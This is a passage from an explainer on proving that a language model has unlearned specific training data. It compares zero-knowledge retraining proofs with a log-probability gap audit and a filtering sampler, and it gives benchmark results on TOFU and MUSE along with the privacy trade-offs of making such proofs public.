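The main obstacle for language models is the amount of computation involved. The framework requires the company to retrain from scratch and to express the whole training calculation in a form that a proof system can handle. Such a proof is more realistic for a small model or a short fine-tuning run, though a proof for a fine-tuning run would cover only the fine-tuning data.

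Even a complete proof covers only the committed model. It does not show that this model produces the replies on the company's website or that the company has deleted its stored copy of the books. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework cannot stop a company from secretly passing the data to someone else.

### The gap between the original and unlearned models

Tiwary and colleagues propose evidence that is much cheaper to produce. The company compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to the same answer:

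G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

If the original model gives each token of the answer about Evelyn Desmet's birthplace a probability of 0.60 and the unlearned model gives it 0.10, G is ln 6, or about 1.8. For a retained author whose probabilities have barely changed, G is close to 0. The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set example has a larger G than a randomly chosen retained one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Tiwary and colleagues also try three related measures and, for each method, report whichever separates the two groups best.

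They judged 11 unlearning methods on TOFU by four criteria: whether the audit score separates the two groups, whether an outsider can spot the removal from the model's replies, how well the model forgets, and how much other knowledge it keeps. None met all four. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Audit shows the change | Replies hide the removal | Forgets | Keeps other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
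| Training to prefer "I don't know" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negative preference optimization | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RMU | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SimNPO | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Gradient ascent | No | Partly | No | No |

A large gap shows that the model has changed more on the forget set than elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the data's influence is gone. The company also calculates the score, so the novelist has to trust the result unless an auditor gets access to both models.

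For methods with a poor audit score, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage that widens the gap directly. It penalises any forget-set answer whose average gap is below 6, which means reducing each token's probability by a factor of about 400. In the earlier truth-ratio example, the original model gave each token of Desmet's answer a probability of 0.60 and a retrained model 0.30, a gap of only 0.7, whereas a gap of 6 would require a probability of about 0.0015. A model that met this target would therefore be much further from the retrained model than one that had forgotten the right amount.

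A wide gap can also make the removal easier for outsiders to notice. Tiwary and colleagues therefore have the original model, not the unlearned one, draft every reply to users. The system measures the gap for each draft. If it is too large, the system rejects the draft and has the original model write another, blocking the words that carried the rejected content. After three further attempts, it returns the draft with the smallest gap, even if that gap is still above the limit.

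With this sampler, the eight-billion-weight model's average audit score on TOFU's largest forget set rose from 0.944 to 0.997, and its score for hiding the removal rose from 0.753 to 0.993. But on MUSE's news articles, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380, because the forgotten and retained articles overlap and the system rejected many legitimate answers.

The high scores for hiding the removal are also somewhat misleading, because any detection rate at or below chance counts as perfect hiding. An outsider whose guesses are consistently wrong can detect the removal by reversing them. When Tiwary and colleagues measured the distance from chance in either direction, the outsider still had an advantage of 0.11 to 0.15 against every method, on a scale where 0.5 is perfect detection.

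A more basic objection is that the sampler still uses the original model, which was trained on the forget set, to write every reply. The company's evidence of deletion comes from an unlearned model that only checks the drafts. Like any filter, the sampler might prevent disclosure, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to the use of the books in training.

### Visible proof and leaving no trace

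Tiwary and colleagues point out that a gap large enough to prove deletion is also large enough to reveal, to anyone who can see it, that the data was in the training set. If a patient wants a clinical assistant to forget a diagnosis, a public certificate of removal could disclose that diagnosis.

Their solution requires that only the company can compare the two models and that the public sees only the filtered replies. Tiwary and colleagues warn that an attacker who obtained the weights could use the deliberately widened gap to extract the deleted data, and that using their method on a model with public weights would carry severe privacy risks. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this danger because they let an outsider check the retraining without seeing either model.

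How public the proof should be depends on whether the request itself is sensitive. For someone with a private record, it is usually safest to give the evidence in confidence, and only to that person or a regulator. The novelist may prefer a public statement, since her authorship is already public and she may want other authors to know that the company removed her books.

The materials an auditor needs can preserve what the company promised to remove. A log that lets an auditor repeat the original training run must include the novelist's text, and the auditor cannot calculate the gap without the original model. *Forget Unlearning* identifies a related danger in unlearning algorithms that store partial calculations to save time. These algorithms can leak deleted information over a series of model releases. If the company retrains fully, it can delete the old log and the original model once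 the auditor has finished with them, because the log of the new run never contained the removed text.
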